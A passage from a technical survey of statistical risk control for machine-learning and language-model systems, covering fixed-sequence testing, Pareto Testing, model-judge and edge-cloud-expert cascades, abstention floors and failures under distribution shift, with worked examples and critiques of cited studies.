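The proof for fixed-sequence testing requires only a list of candidates fixed in advance, with a true risk and a valid p-value for each. A candidate can therefore be a single threshold, a pair of thresholds, a model, a prompt or a policy that decides what a system does at each step. The operator can run every candidate on the same calibration questions.

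Thresholds on one score have a natural order because releasing more answers is usually riskier, but three models from different developers have no such order. If the second model fails, the scan stops even though the operator has learned nothing about the third. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) describes the same difficulty for large sets of settings without a clear structure. The order then has to come from outside the calibration set, or from one part of the setting that behaves like a threshold.

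An operator choosing among five models can test each model's thresholds in a separate fixed sequence, from the smallest useful threshold upwards, and give each sequence a fifth of delta. If delta is 0.10, every test runs at 0.02, and a threshold that releases 400 answers passes a 10% tolerance with up to 27 errors, compared with 31 for a single model. Delta is divided the same way for several starting points. The operator can deploy whichever certified model answers the most questions.

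### Several error rates: take the largest p-value

Suppose the operator wants selective risk to be at most 10% and the system to withhold at most 75% of answers. The null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that at least one of these rates exceeds its tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each rate and use the larger one.

To see that this is valid, suppose a candidate is unsafe. At least one of its rates is then above its tolerance, and which one depends on the population, not on the calibration set. Call that rate's p-value p′. The largest p-value can be at most u only if p′ is too, so

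P( largest p-value ≤ u ) ≤ P( p′ ≤ u ) ≤ u.

Testing a candidate on several error rates needs no correction for the number of rates, because a candidate is falsely accepted only if it passes every test, including the one for a rate it violates. The tests can be of different kinds, such as a binomial test for one rate and a betting test for another.

Here are the six invented thresholds from the worked example, with the second rate added:

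| Released | p-value, selective risk against 10% | p-value, share withheld against 75% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 200 | 0.00015 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 300 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 400 | 0.052 | near 0 | 0.052 |
| 500 | 0.25 | near 0 | 0.25 |
| 600 | 0.055 | near 0 | 0.055 |

The two rates move in opposite directions, so the safe thresholds are in the middle of the list. A scan that starts at the smallest threshold fails immediately, because that threshold withholds 90% of answers. The operator can instead use unlabelled questions to plan a scan that starts at the third threshold. With delta at 0.10, that scan certifies 300 and 400 and stops at 500.

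Some operators split delta between the rates as a precaution, but this adds nothing to the guarantee. With the split, each test would run at level 0.05, and the threshold that releases 400 answers would fail because its p-value is 0.052.

Extra error rates make certification harder, because a safe candidate has to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

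### Two rates, then three, on images

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a system that rejects images unlike its training data and returns a set of possible labels for the rest. One threshold controls how unusual an image must be for rejection, and the other controls how many labels the system includes. They required the system to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to leave out the right label in at most 1% of the sets it returned. Each threshold had 1,001 possible values, which made about a million pairs, so Bonferroni's correction would have required testing each pair at a level of about one in 10 million.

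Each rate moves in one direction with its own threshold, so the search can start from the pair of thresholds where both rates are lowest. Two of the designs are graphs that pass the error budget, delta, outwards from safe pairs. A third uses half of delta to find the strictest rejection threshold that passes, then holds it fixed while scanning the label threshold. The list for that second scan depends on where the first scan stopped, so the fixed-sequence proof doesn't cover it directly. The graphs avoid this because the operator fixes them in advance.

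With 8,000 calibration images and a delta of 0.10, the graph procedure exceeded a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits, which matches delta. Some of these violations may be measurement noise, because each split had only 2,000 test images. The system also rejected over 99% of the images from ImageNet.

The second experiment used a program that finds objects in photographs, outlines them and names them. It had three rates to control:

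- the share of real objects that it missed or misnamed
- how poorly its outlines overlapped the true ones
- how often its list of possible names left out the right one

The tolerances were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The last is stricter than it looks, because a detected object that matches nothing real also counts as a failure. (The figure captions give 0.25, which is the same limit stated as a minimum success rate.)

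Three parameters produced 6,250 settings, and changing any one of them could affect all three error rates, so there was no obvious order in which to test the settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues learned an order from a separate part of the data. For a series of target values from 0 to 1, they picked the setting whose three p-values were jointly closest to the target. The resulting order starts with settings well inside all three limits and approaches the limits together. They then ran fixed-sequence testing in that order on fresh data.

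All three error rates stayed under control over 1,000 splits of 5,000 photographs, but only the naming rate came close to its limit. The setting was chosen from the certified ones with short lists of names as the first priority, which left the other two rates well below their limits.

### Pareto Testing

Operators often want the setting that runs fastest or uses the least computation while keeping the error rates under control. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, choose the order of the tests with that goal in mind. Their example is BERT, a language model used to classify text, which runs faster if it skips some words, stops at an early layer or drops some of its attention heads (internal components). Each of these has its own threshold, and trying 20, 18 and 18 values for the three gives 6,480 settings.

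The method splits the calibration data in two:

1. On the first part, estimate every error rate and every cost for each setting.
2. Keep only the *Pareto frontier*, the settings that no other setting beats on all measures.
3. Sort the frontier by largest p-value, smallest first.
4. On the second part, run fixed-sequence testing in that order at the full delta.
5. Among the certified settings, choose the one with the best cost.

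Suppose setting A loses 1% of accuracy and uses 80% of the full compute, B loses 2% and uses 60%, C loses 2.2% and uses 75%, and D loses 4% and uses 40%. B is better than C on both measures, so testing C can't help the operator, and the method tests only A, B and D. Sorting all four by p-value would put C between B and D, and if C failed, the scan would never reach D. A grid of 6,480 settings can contain many like C.

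As with any order learned from separate data, a mistake in the first stage can waste tests but can't break the guarantee.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues compared methods on five text-classification tasks, limiting the share of examples that the full model gets right and the faster one gets wrong. They used tolerances from 2.5% to 20% and set delta at 0.10. Among the methods with a guarantee, Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation on every task and at every tolerance. Sorting all settings by p-value led to settings that needed more computation. In a check on one task with 100 random splits, the uncorrected searches exceeded the limit more than 10% of the time, while the corrected ones exceeded it no more than 10% of the time.

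They also controlled accuracy separately for each class, which seems to require a small calibration set per class. They avoid this by giving every example outside class y a loss of exactly alpha. The average loss is then

P(y) × (risk within class y) + (1 − P(y)) × α,

where P(y) is the share of examples in the class. This is at most alpha exactly when the risk within the class is. Every rate then has the same sample size, and the method takes the largest p-value as before. The extra examples carry no information about the class, however, so a rare class remains hard to certify.

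The operator can compute the frontier by trying only some of the settings. A standard optimisation program gave reasonable results after 50 evaluations, and better ones with more. The operator can also mix certified settings, for instance by using one that uses less compute for a randomly chosen 70% of inputs and a more accurate one for the rest. For rates averaged over all inputs, the mixture's risk is the weighted average of the two settings' risks, so if each is at most alpha, the mixture's risk is too.

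### Choosing the tolerance after seeing the trade-off

An operator who sees a plot of error against cost may be tempted to choose the tolerance from it. Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, measured how this affects the guarantee, using a model that labelled photographs with any of 80 kinds of object. They chose the threshold with the smallest sum of the proportions of missed and false labels on the calibration set, then quoted the upper bound on the miss rate at that threshold as if they had fixed it in advance. With 300 or 500 calibration images, the true miss rate exceeded the quoted bound in 14% of draws, more than the 10% allowed by their delta of 0.10.

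A uniform bound holds for all thresholds at once, so the operator can choose any threshold, for any reason, and quote its bound. For a loss between 0 and 1 that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, the same direction for every example, the margin is √( ln(e/δ)/(2n) ). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.10, that is 0.041, compared with 0.034 for a single threshold.

Quoting bounds on two rates this way requires splitting delta between them, because the guarantee fails if either bound is wrong. Splitting delta raises the margin for each rate to 0.045. Nguyen and colleagues also give a resampling method with smaller margins, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

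### Parallel sequences: a small model, a large model and an expert

Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, certify pairs of thresholds for a system that answers technical questions. A small "edge" model near the user tries first, a larger cloud model takes some of the questions that remain, and a human expert answers the rest. Each model produces an uncertainty score, based on disagreement within an ensemble, and a confidence score for its answer. The system uses a limit on uncertainty, ε, and a minimum confidence, λ:

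- If the edge model's uncertainty is below ε and its confidence is above λ, it answers.
- If its uncertainty is below ε but its confidence is too low, the question goes straight to the expert.
- If its uncertainty is ε or more, the question goes to the cloud model, which answers if it passes both tests and otherwise passes the question to the expert.

The loss is 1 if the final answer differs from the expert's, so questions that reach the expert have a loss of 0.

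With ε fixed, raising λ can only send more questions to the expert, so the error rate never rises. Changing ε has no such predictable effect. A higher ε moves some questions from the cloud model to the edge model, which may answer them worse, and others from the cloud model to the expert, who answers them better. (The paper's prose reverses the movement between edge and cloud that its formulas imply, but the error rate can go either way in both versions.)

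Hou and colleagues therefore run one sequence for each of five values of ε, starting at the highest of 100 λ values and working down. Dividing a delta of 0.05 among the five sequences lets each test run at level 0.01, while Bonferroni's correction for all 500 pairs of ε and λ would require 0.0001. With Hoeffding's bound, 100 calibration questions and a tolerance of 30%, a pair passes with up to 14 errors at level 0.01 and up to 8 at 0.0001. Because the loss is 0 or 1, they could have used the exact binomial test, which allows up to 19 errors at 0.01.

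These sequences don't have the usual difficulty with the first threshold, because the error rate is calculated over all questions asked. At the highest λ, every question goes to the expert, so all 100 questions count as examples without an error.

In 200 repetitions on a set of multiple-choice telecommunications questions, both corrected methods met the requirement, but an uncorrected grid search did not. The parallel sequences also cost less than Bonferroni's correction, and the difference grew with the size of the grid.

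However, some tests at other settings were impossible to pass. With 10 calibration questions, even zero errors gives a Hoeffding p-value of 0.17, so the system has to send every question to the expert. The same happens with 100 questions if the tolerance is 10%. In these cases, the error limit holds only because the models never answer.

The cost figures are also rough. An answer costs 1.5 units from the edge model, 7 from the cloud model and 10 from the expert. One version of the system queries each model with ten prompts and multiplies the model costs by ten, which makes the edge model more expensive than the expert.

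### Forty-five policies for trimming an agent's history

*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. An agent's record of failed attempts takes up space in every later prompt, but it can stop the agent from repeating them. At a checkpoint, a policy can keep a block of failures, replace it with a short summary or delete it.

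To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues restarted the agent from the same state under all three options, with three random seeds each, and compared success and prompt length. Two learned scores predict the harm and the saving from an edit. A policy edits only if the predicted harm is below one threshold and the predicted saving is above another. Nine harm thresholds and five saving thresholds give 45 policies. Chen and colleagues used separate development tasks to order these policies, roughly from the fewest edits to the most.

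They controlled two rates, each with a tolerance of 20%:

- the share of tasks in which at least one edit lowered the agent's measured success
- the share of tasks in which the edits, taken together, saved nothing

The 5% failure probability was split between the two rates, although the largest-p-value argument makes this unnecessary. With 30 calibration tasks, a test at 0.025 allows one failed task, and a test at 0.05 allows two.

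For Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model, none of the 64 edits in the development data was harmful. The harm score was therefore the same everywhere, so its nine thresholds had identical effects and the 45 entries contained only five distinct policies. Duplicates don't reduce the power of a fixed sequence, because a repeated policy passes whenever the original does. A Bonferroni correction for 45 candidates would instead test each one at a significance level of 0.0011. Thirty tasks without a failure give a p-value of 0.0012, so no policy could have passed.

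All five policies passed, and the rule was to deploy the last one that passed. That policy edited 10 of 41 checkpoints, with no harmful task and one task that saved nothing, and its upper bounds on the two rates were 0.116 and 0.172. The guarantee would also have held for the second policy, which saved more on the calibration data, about 2,790 tokens per checkpoint compared with 2,380.

The certificate doesn't cover an agent that edits its history repeatedly during one task, because each measured run contained only one edit. Also, 15 of the 30 calibration tasks had no checkpoint, so there was nothing to edit and they were counted as successes. With only the other 15 tasks, even a policy with no failures would have had a bound of 0.218 at the same level, which is above the tolerance.

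On 37 held-out checkpoints, the certified policy made 16 edits. The agent succeeded 91.9% of the time, the same as with its full history, and used 2.13% fewer prompt tokens. An uncertified rule based on the same two scores had the same success rate and token reduction. Deleting every block reduced prompt tokens by 8.9%, but lowered success to 90.1% and harmed one of 19 tasks.

Chen and colleagues calibrated a separate policy for each of five models, and each certificate has its own 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one of the five is false could therefore be as high as 25%. Keeping that chance at 5% would mean calibrating each model at 1%. At that level, Hunyuan's second policy would have narrowly failed, because its largest p-value was 0.0105. That would have left only the first policy, which edited 2 of the 41 checkpoints.

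## What has the method certified for language models, and when can it certify nothing?

Most applications to language models share one design. A cheap source gives an answer with a confidence score, and the system accepts the answer if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the system uses a more expensive source, such as a stronger model, a longer computation or a person. Rejecting a cheap answer therefore costs money, but the question still gets answered. The guarantee limits the error rate among the cheap answers that the system accepts.

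### Model judges in place of human ones

Developers often ask a language model which of two outputs is better, because asking people is slow and expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studies when a model's judgment can replace the majority judgment of human annotators. The loss is 1 when the model disagrees with the majority and 0 otherwise, so a target of 90% agreement means a tolerated error rate of 10%.

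To get a confidence score, they show the judge a few of one annotator's verdicts and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair. They repeat this for up to five annotators and average the predicted probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. They then run fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound, starting with the most confident verdicts.

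The full system has three judges. Mistral-7B goes first, GPT-3.5 takes the pairs on which Mistral has low confidence, and GPT-4 takes the rest. Each judge gets a third of delta. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it is within the tolerance whenever all three are.

The printed proof takes a bound that holds for a fixed threshold and applies it to the threshold that the scan selects. The fixed-sequence argument justifies this step if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance. The proof also doesn't address how the second judge's calibration examples depend on where the first scan stopped. This dependence probably matters little, because the first scan uses hardly any of the labels needed for the second scan.

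Jung and colleagues repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with delta at 0.10 and 392 or 500 calibration examples. The last column is for GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen on observed agreement and no confidence bound:

| Dataset | Agreement target | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target | Splits that met it without a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
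| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

On ChatArena, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts, and the two cheaper models gave the rest.

The success rates match the guaranteed 90% almost exactly, which is slightly suspicious, since splitting delta three ways should usually push them above it. It is harder to explain how one version of the system, with an 80% target on ChatArena, met the target in 90.5% of splits when its agreement averaged only 80.2%. GPT-4 without any filter averaged 77.8% and reached 80% in 13.9% of splits, which suggests that agreement varied by about 2 points between test sets by chance. With that much variation around an average of 80.2%, the success rate should have been nearer 55%. The advantage over thresholds without a bound is large, but the exact success rates should be treated with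 some caution.

### A cheap model in place of a costly one

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) applies the idea to large text datasets. Its system, BARGAIN, uses a cheap model's labels for records where the model's confidence is high and sends the rest to an expensive model. In the paper's four language-model datasets, the cheap model was GPT-4o-mini and the expensive one was GPT-4o. The accepted GPT-4o-mini labels had to match GPT-4o's at least 90% of the time, with delta set to 0.10.

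The target is agreement with GPT-4o, not accuracy. If GPT-4o is wrong on 10% of the accepted records, the cheap model could be wrong on as many as 20%.

This setting is ideal for the method in one respect, because the population is the dataset itself and BARGAIN draws its calibration records from it at random. The calibration data therefore match the population by design, which most operators have to assume.

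BARGAIN spaces 20 thresholds evenly through the ranked confidence scores, tests the strictest first and stops at the first failure. It samples records above the current threshold and has GPT-4o label them until that threshold passes or looks unlikely to pass. It can check the result after every label because it uses a betting test.

This table shows the share of GPT-4o calls that each method avoided, after counting the calls for calibration labels. Each figure is an average over 50 runs:

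| Dataset | Hoeffding with a union bound | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 0% | 41.8% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 0% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
| Film scripts | 6.8% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 0% | 48.1% | 42.9% |

Fixed-sequence testing probably contributed little to the improvement. When Zeighami and colleagues ran the Hoeffding method with a fixed order instead of the union bound, it performed about the same. In another task, the system had to find as many relevant records as possible while keeping 90% of its selections relevant. On the Wikipedia discussions, the Hoeffding method found 40% of the relevant records, and a betting test with a fixed order found 43%. Choosing during the scan which records were useful to label raised this to 86%.

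On the film scripts, BARGAIN with a single threshold saved nothing, while the Hoeffding method saved a little. Zeighami and colleagues suggest that no single threshold suited both classes. BARGAIN may also have missed later thresholds that would have passed, because it stopped at the first failure.

### Direct answers in place of long reasoning

Some models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. On one such model, Qwen3.5-4B, a direct answer took about 0.15 seconds and reasoning took a median of 30 seconds. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, used fixed-sequence testing to decide which direct answers to accept on questions with a fixed set of options. They calibrated on 5,582 decisions with delta at 0.05 and tested on another 8,359. Each cell gives the share of test decisions answered directly, then the error rate among those answers:

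| Tolerance | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 6.9%, 0.5% wrong |
| 2% | none | none | 3.5%, 0.0% wrong | 10.5%, 1.0% wrong |
| 5% | 6.5%, 1.1% wrong | none | 24.5%, 3.9% wrong | 23.2%, 4.2% wrong |
| 10% | 16.6%, 8.3% wrong | 17.0%, 6.8% wrong | 38.3%, 9.9% wrong | 37.6%, 10.5% wrong |

At a 5% tolerance, Qwen3.5-27B could skip reasoning on about a quarter of decisions. The guarantee doesn't cover the other three quarters. Even when the model reasoned about every decision, it got 17.3% wrong.

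Many of the decisions came from shared templates, so Ding and colleagues counted each group of related decisions as one example and scaled the number of errors to match. This avoids treating near-copies as independent evidence, but it makes the guarantee approximate, because a group's error rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the exact binomial bound is proved only for losses of 0 or 1.

### What one overrun shows

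At the 10% tolerance, 10.5% of Qwen3.8-27B's accepted answers were wrong. Ding and colleagues report this as a violation because they had decided before the runs that every test error rate should stay within its tolerance, but the result doesn't refute the guarantee.

The 10.5% risk is an estimate from about 3,140 accepted test decisions, with a 95% interval of 9.5% to 11.7%. The threshold may still be safe, because if the true risk were exactly 10%, a test set of this size would give an estimate of 10.5% or more about one time in six. Chance differences are even larger when decisions are related.

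One unsafe threshold would not refute the guarantee, which allows them in up to 5% of calibration draws. The table covers 16 calibrations (four models at four tolerances), so a method that works as promised could still produce an average of 0.8 unsafe thresholds per table. Refuting the guarantee would require repeating the calibration on many fresh samples and finding unsafe thresholds in clearly more than 5% of them.

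### The least that any rule must withhold

All of these systems withhold a large share of answers. Some of that is unavoidable, and Kotte derives the minimum. Let μ be the model's risk when it releases everything, and let a be the share of outputs that the system withholds. The overall risk is a weighted average:

μ = (1 − a) × (risk among released outputs) + a × (average loss among withheld outputs).

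If the system is within its tolerance, the risk among released outputs is at most α. The average loss among withheld outputs can't exceed 1. So

μ ≤ (1 − a)α + a,

and rearranging gives

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

This is the abstention floor, and it applies whenever μ is above α. A rule that is allowed to fail with some probability can abstain less often than the floor only in the draws where its threshold is unsafe.

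Kotte's example is a 72-billion-parameter model with a μ of 0.24 when extracting names from text in the CoNLL-2003 benchmark. At a tolerance of 0.10, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. If 240 of 1,000 outputs are entirely wrong and the rest are right, withholding 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 errors among 844 released outputs, just under 10%. Withholding only 155 leaves 85 errors among 845, just over 10%.

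The floor is slightly lower if the operator limits wrong answers per question asked. The number of wrong answers released then only has to fall from 240 to 100, which can be done by withholding 14% of answers.

Only a better model or a looser tolerance can lower the floor, not more calibration data or a tighter bound. The operator can estimate the floor from a modest labelled sample before calibrating. At a 10% tolerance, the floor averaged over Kotte's five smaller models was zero for extracting structured data, 38% for the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 78% for NQ Open.

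### How a poor score adds to the floor

To reach the floor, the system must withhold only entirely wrong outputs, so its score must rank all of them as more uncertain than the right ones. If the score is pure noise, 24% of the released outputs are wrong at every threshold, and the only safe choice is to release nothing.

Most scores fall between these extremes. Suppose the score only separates the outputs into two equal halves, with error rates of 8% and 40%, so the average is still 24%. The system can release the better half and very little of the other, so it has to withhold about 47% of outputs, three times the floor.

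The results from Jung and colleagues allow a comparison on real data. These figures are for GPT-4 alone, with the threshold set on observed agreement. That rule leaves no margin for chance, so almost all of the gap between the last two columns comes from the score:

| Dataset | GPT-4's disagreement with people | Tolerance | Floor | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 21.2% | 10% | 12% | 42% |
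| ChatArena | 21.5% | 15% | 8% | 39% |
| Auto-J | 36.8% | 20% | 21% | 57% |

GPT-4 withheld 30 to 36 percentage points more than the floor, even with a score that ranked verdicts better than its stated confidence did. When Zeighami and colleagues added random noise to the cheap model's scores, the benefit of every method they tested fell towards zero.

Better scores are not easy to find. Kotte combined several uncertainty scores using logistic regression on separate data. The combined score ranked outputs only slightly better and didn't increase the number of settings that passed.

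Graded losses can further raise the minimum share of outputs withheld. If half of the outputs have a loss of 0.48 and the rest have a loss of 0, μ is still 0.24. But withholding an output removes at most 0.48 of loss instead of 1, so the method must withhold at least 37% of outputs, even with a perfect score.

### When nothing passes

Kotte uses the floor to explain why so few settings passed at strict tolerances. The floor can explain this only in part, because it is below 100% for any model that is ever right. When a procedure certifies nothing, either the model's most confident answers are not reliable enough or the calibration set has too few of them.

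Wang and colleagues give an example of the first problem. Qwen2.5-7B got about 55% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so at least 52% of its answers must be withheld to meet a 5% tolerance. Learn then Test withheld all of them in each of 100 repetitions, even with nearly 6,000 labelled questions. A search with almost no allowance for sampling error released only 2.6% of answers, and 7.3% of those were wrong. The model made errors even among its most confident answers, so there was almost nothing safe to certify.

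A small sample can cause the same outcome, as in the 1% row for Ding and colleagues. They start each scan at the first threshold with enough groups to pass if none has an error, which takes at least 299 groups at a 1% tolerance, so a single error at the start ends the scan.

This may explain why the method certified no threshold for Qwen3.5-9B at a 5% tolerance but did certify one for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. At that tolerance, the scan starts with about 59 groups. If the true risk at that starting point is 2%, the first test has only a 30% chance of passing. Starting at 181 groups would allow four errors and raise the chance to about 70% at the same risk.

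Rare cases cause a similar shortage. Zeighami and colleagues also tried to find at least 90% of the relevant records in TACRED, a text-classification dataset in which about 2% of records are relevant. A random sample of 400 labels contains about eight relevant records. Certifying at a delta of 0.10 that the system misses at most 10% of all relevant records requires at least 22 in the sample, even if it misses none of those. The system therefore had to return nearly everything, and only 2.4% of what it returned was relevant. A variant that ignores score ranges where relevant records are sparse raised that share to 22%, but its guarantee doesn't cover the relevant records in those ranges.

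### When the stronger promise released more answers

Wang and colleagues compared how many answers two methods release. The first was Learn then Test, whose guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for the chosen threshold. It used the exact binomial test on 20 thresholds with Bonferroni's correction and δ = 0.05. The second was their own method, the limited search upwards from a certified starting threshold, whose guarantee holds only on average. They ran 100 repetitions for each of the 60 combinations of three question sets, four Qwen models and five tolerances from 5% to 30%.

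Learn then Test released more answers than the other method in 51 cells. In three cells, neither method released anything. In the other six, both methods released over 99% of answers, with Learn then Test's share lower by less than 0.3 percentage points. The result was the same whether Learn then Test used as many labels as the other method or fewer than half as many.

The difference was sometimes large. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% tolerance, Learn then Test released 99.9% of answers, of which 16.0% were wrong. The other method released 77.5%, of which 7.8% were wrong. The model's overall error rate was already below the tolerance, so neither method needed to withhold any answers.

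Learn then Test's error rate, pooled over the repetitions, was within the tolerance in every cell where it released answers. Delta controls how often the error rate from a single calibration exceeds the tolerance, which the pooled rates don't measure.

Learn then Test limits how often a calibration draw gives an unsafe threshold, while the other method limits the error rate averaged over draws. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, with a 10% tolerance, a procedure whose risk is exactly 10% in 95% of draws and 100% in the rest would meet the first guarantee, but its average risk would be 14.5%.

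The comparison therefore doesn't show that the stronger guarantee generally releases more answers. When the error rate is measured as wrong answers per question asked, the average guarantee allowed 99 errors in the running example and the stronger one allowed 87. Selective risk can fall as the threshold rises, so the proof of the average guarantee assumes that every answer added above the starting threshold could be wrong. Wang and colleagues also chose the starting threshold with the largest safety margin rather than the one that released the most answers. When they switched to the largest certified starting threshold on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B, their method released 99.97% of answers instead of 77.5%. They conclude that Learn then Test may be preferable when an operator calibrates a system once and then deploys it.

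## What breaks the guarantee in practice?

If an operator calibrates only once, the guarantee holds only while future questions resemble the calibration questions. The proofs also require independent examples, correct labels and calibration data that played no part in building the system. Violations of these conditions don't show up in the calculation, so the operator has to check each condition separately.

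### New groups of inputs

Zhou and Wang measured the effect of a changed population by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. The data had six groups with base error rates from 5% to 45%. A random split put all six groups in both the calibration and the test set, while a grouped split calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. These are the shares of 100 trials in which the error rate exceeded the tolerance, with the exact binomial bound and delta at 0.10:

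| Tolerance | Random split | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, with the remedy below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

Switching from a random split to a grouped one raised overruns from at most 1% to between 9% and 30% across the binomial and betting bounds. Only the split changed, so the bounds themselves did not cause the increase. At a 10% tolerance, the system accepted 64% of inputs after the random split and 62% after the grouped one, so an operator who tracked only the acceptance rate would not have noticed the problem.

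Real data gave a mixed picture. For machine sounds, at a tolerance of 40%, overruns rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scores. With one of the scores, the threshold failed in 63% of the runs that tested on valves and in none of the others. For AI-generated images, overruns reached at most 6%, which is within the permitted 10%. But the result depended heavily on which image generators were missing from calibration. At a 20% tolerance, the threshold never failed when the test set had at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it had all three. (Only 1 in 35 possible splits does that, so "always" probably means about three runs.)

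As a remedy, Zhou and Wang computed a threshold for each calibration group and deployed the smallest. This nearly eliminated the overruns at a 10% tolerance, but acceptance fell from 62% of inputs to 2%. Part of that drop is avoidable. They divided delta among three groups and 200 thresholds per group, so each group needed 83 accepted examples without an error. A fixed sequence could instead test each common threshold at the full delta, using the largest p-value across the groups, and would need only 22 such examples per group.

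Neither version gives a guarantee for a group that was absent from calibration. That would require the calibration groups to be random draws from a population of groups, and three groups give a sample size of only three. Even if the operator knew for certain which sampled groups were safe, it would take at least 22 groups, all of them safe, to show at a delta of 0.10 that at most 10% of all groups are unsafe.

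### Moving to another dataset

Kotte tested a larger change by calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another, for example moving from names in news articles to names in social media posts. The risk exceeded the 10% tolerance in 14 of 16 transfers. However, the models did badly on the new datasets, with average losses between 0.40 and 0.84. Even with a perfect uncertainty score, they would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of outputs to meet the tolerance, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing the data.

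Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each output according to the loss just observed. It helped when the change was gradual. In 25 settings that split the data by its original order, a fixed threshold failed in 15 and the adaptive one in 1. On the 16 transfers, it failed as often as the fixed threshold at all seven step sizes. The method steers the loss per question asked towards alpha in the long run, which doesn't limit the error rate among released answers. (The printed update also moves the threshold the wrong way for Kotte's score, which looks like a sign error.)

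A monitor that withholds outputs whenever it can't certify their risk had no violations on the 16 transfers, because it certified none of them. On data where the tolerance was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. The monitor requires the loss on every output, including those it withholds, so it suits systems with an automatic checker better than those that rely on human labels.

### Reweighting for a known change

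Old calibration data can still be useful if the operator knows how the mix of questions has changed. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are easy and 20% are hard, but users ask equal numbers of each. The system releases wrong answers to 2% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones. The risk is then 4% in the calibration population and 7% in use.

A question's weight is the frequency of its type in use divided by the frequency of that type in calibration. That gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for easy questions and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard ones. Multiplying each loss by its weight raises the expected average from 4% to the correct 7%. For selective risk, the operator can apply the same weights to the running total of wrong and right releases.

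This correction has two requirements besides the weights. First, the chance of an error on a given question must not change, a condition known as covariate shift. If the right answer to a question about current events changes after calibration, weights can't correct for the change. Second, the calibration data must contain every kind of question that users ask, since no weight can make up for a missing kind.

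*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses the weights to select a subsample, keeping each calibration example with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the example, this keeps all 200 hard questions and about 200 of the 800 easy ones. These roughly 400 questions behave like independent draws from the new population, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies, but the operator loses about 600 labels.

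Weighting the losses directly keeps all 1,000 labels, but the weighted losses can reach 2.5 instead of 1. That raises the simple Hoeffding margin from 0.034 to 0.085, which is wider than the 0.054 for the 400 retained questions. The error term in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* also grows in proportion to the largest weight. Direct weighting therefore needs a bound that accounts for how much the losses vary. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) extended Learn then Test this way in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*. In tests on synthetic fraud data and image classification, they found it consistently less conservative than discarding examples.

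### When the weights are estimates

Operators rarely know the weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new, unlabelled ones and deriving the weights from its predicted probabilities. The guarantee then also depends on how good that classifier is.

Evidence is divided on whether the guarantee holds when weights are estimated from data. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, warn that weighted prediction sets can fall well short of their target coverage when the weights are unbounded or estimated. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) reports that its selective method controlled risk with estimated weights in three simulated shifts, but those shifts had bounded weights, which is the easier case. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*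 (2023) describes a more cautious option, which is to compute an interval for each weight and choose a threshold that is valid for every combination of weights inside the intervals.

A method that guards against false certification may certify very little. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants to certify both a limit on selective risk and a minimum share of questions answered. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify both across all shifts within that limit, however large the samples. Their practical method assumes that the weight is constant within categories fixed in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version given the exact weights certified 583 and the version that estimated them certified 8, neither falsely. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia passages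 to questions about news articles, the method certified nothing.

### Several answers to one question

Repeated or related questions make a calibration set look larger than it is. The pool that Lee and colleagues used to test their answer-checking system had 2,331 answers to only 492 mathematics problems, because five related models had attempted the same problems. The intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly errors on the same problem go together, was 0.45. Only 4.25% of all answers were wrong, but this correlation implies that when one answer to a problem is wrong, another answer to the same problem is wrong about 47% of the time.

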